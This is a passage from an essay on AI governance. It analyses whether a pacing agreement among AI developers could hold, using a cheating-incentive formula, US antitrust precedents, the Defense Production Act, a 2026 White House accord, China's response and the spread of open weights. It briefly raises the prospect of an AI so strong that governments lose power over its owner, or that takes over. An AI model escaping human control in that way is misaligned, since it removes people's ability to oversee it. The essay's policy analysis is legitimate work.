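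The European cartel also shows that illegality doesn't always make a pact short-lived, since it lasted about as long as the average price-fixing cartel. But the car makers met in private and had few serious rivals in the market for expensive German diesel cars. A pacing agreement among AI developers would have to be fairly public to reassure anyone, and its members would face a larger number of capable outsiders.

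### What a government could add

A government could make cheating unprofitable. Suppose, as before, that a cheat has a probability q of gaining an unbeatable lead, and that the government has a probability g of stopping it from earning anything by cheating. No member then gains by cheating if

g ≥ 1 − 1/[n(1 − δ(1 − q))].

If cheating has a 50% chance (q) of producing an unbeatable lead, four members with a discount factor of 0.95 can't sustain a pact by themselves. They can if the government stops a cheat at least 53% of the time. If cheating is certain to produce an unbeatable lead, the government has to stop it at least 75% of the time. Both figures assume that the government still has power over the winner, which would be doubtful if the winner's AI were as strong as some people fear.

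A statute could also bind domestic developers that don't join the agreement. California did this for raisins in 1940, when it required growers to hand over more than two-thirds of their crop to a committee that controlled sales. A grower sued to sell his own raisins, but in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld the scheme because the Sherman Act doesn't prevent a state from restricting competition as a matter of state policy. A private cartel could not have forced him to join. The scheme also worked because nearly all American raisins came from California, and no country controls AI development to that extent.

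Felstead considers a federal statute the cleanest way to arrange a pause, but unlikely in the near future. If the law required every developer to stop at certain levels of capability, a company that stopped would be complying with the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Meta couldn't avoid the limit by refusing to sign an agreement.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the US government approve voluntary agreements among competitors to deal with threats to national defence. Companies that follow these agreements have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that a less restrictive agreement couldn't achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. It might be able to argue that uncontrolled AI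 agents threaten national defence, but an agreement would bind only the companies that joined.

Informal encouragement from officials would not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought surplus petrol from small refiners to support its price, and claimed that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that this made no difference, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

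That ruling limits how much the White House Accord on Super Intelligence could help a pact. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Each company can take these steps alone, so they involve little antitrust risk, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It may help a future pacing agreement mainly because Meta and SpaceXAI signed it, since auditors could eventually check a limit on pace if Congress passed one.

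The Trump administration opposes limits on AI development, so developers can't rely on it to enforce a slowdown. Trump called the idea that AI could take over the world a "HOAX" and has described efforts to restrain the technology as part of a conspiracy. A later administration that supported a limit would still need Congress to make it last.

China's reaction was hostile too. State media saw Amodei's proposal as a response to Chinese competition, partly because he also wanted to widen the American lead. According to Tom's Hardware, China Daily compared it to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Chinese officials have an interest in rejecting a plan that would keep their companies behind, but the criticism is still reasonable, because a country has little reason to join a pact meant to preserve another country's lead.

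If China agreed to a joint slowdown, its developers might be safer from American lawsuits than their American partners. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices, and the companies replied that Chinese law had required them to. The buyers won a jury verdict and about $147 million in damages, but in 2021 an appeals court dismissed the case out of respect for China's interests as a foreign state. Chinese AI developers under a similar order could make the same argument. American developers would need a statute, or a treaty that Congress had put into effect, for similar protection.

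Without China's cooperation, national law has only a limited effect on open weights. The United States could forbid American cloud companies to host a Chinese model and American businesses to use it, but it couldn't stop a developer in Beijing from publishing the weights or people elsewhere from running them. Americans could also download the weights from abroad, and officials would struggle to find every copy. The US government had this problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then gave up. A large AI model is easier to control in one respect, because running it for many users takes a data centre, which is harder to hide than a program on a home computer.

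A ban on foreign models would help a price cartel more than a pacing agreement. American banks and hospitals would mostly obey it, so the cartel could keep charging them high prices while customers abroad switched to cheaper models. Criminals and foreign governments would ignore the ban. A pacing agreement meant to keep a dangerous ability from them would fail if a foreign developer published a model with that ability, even if the members lost no customers.
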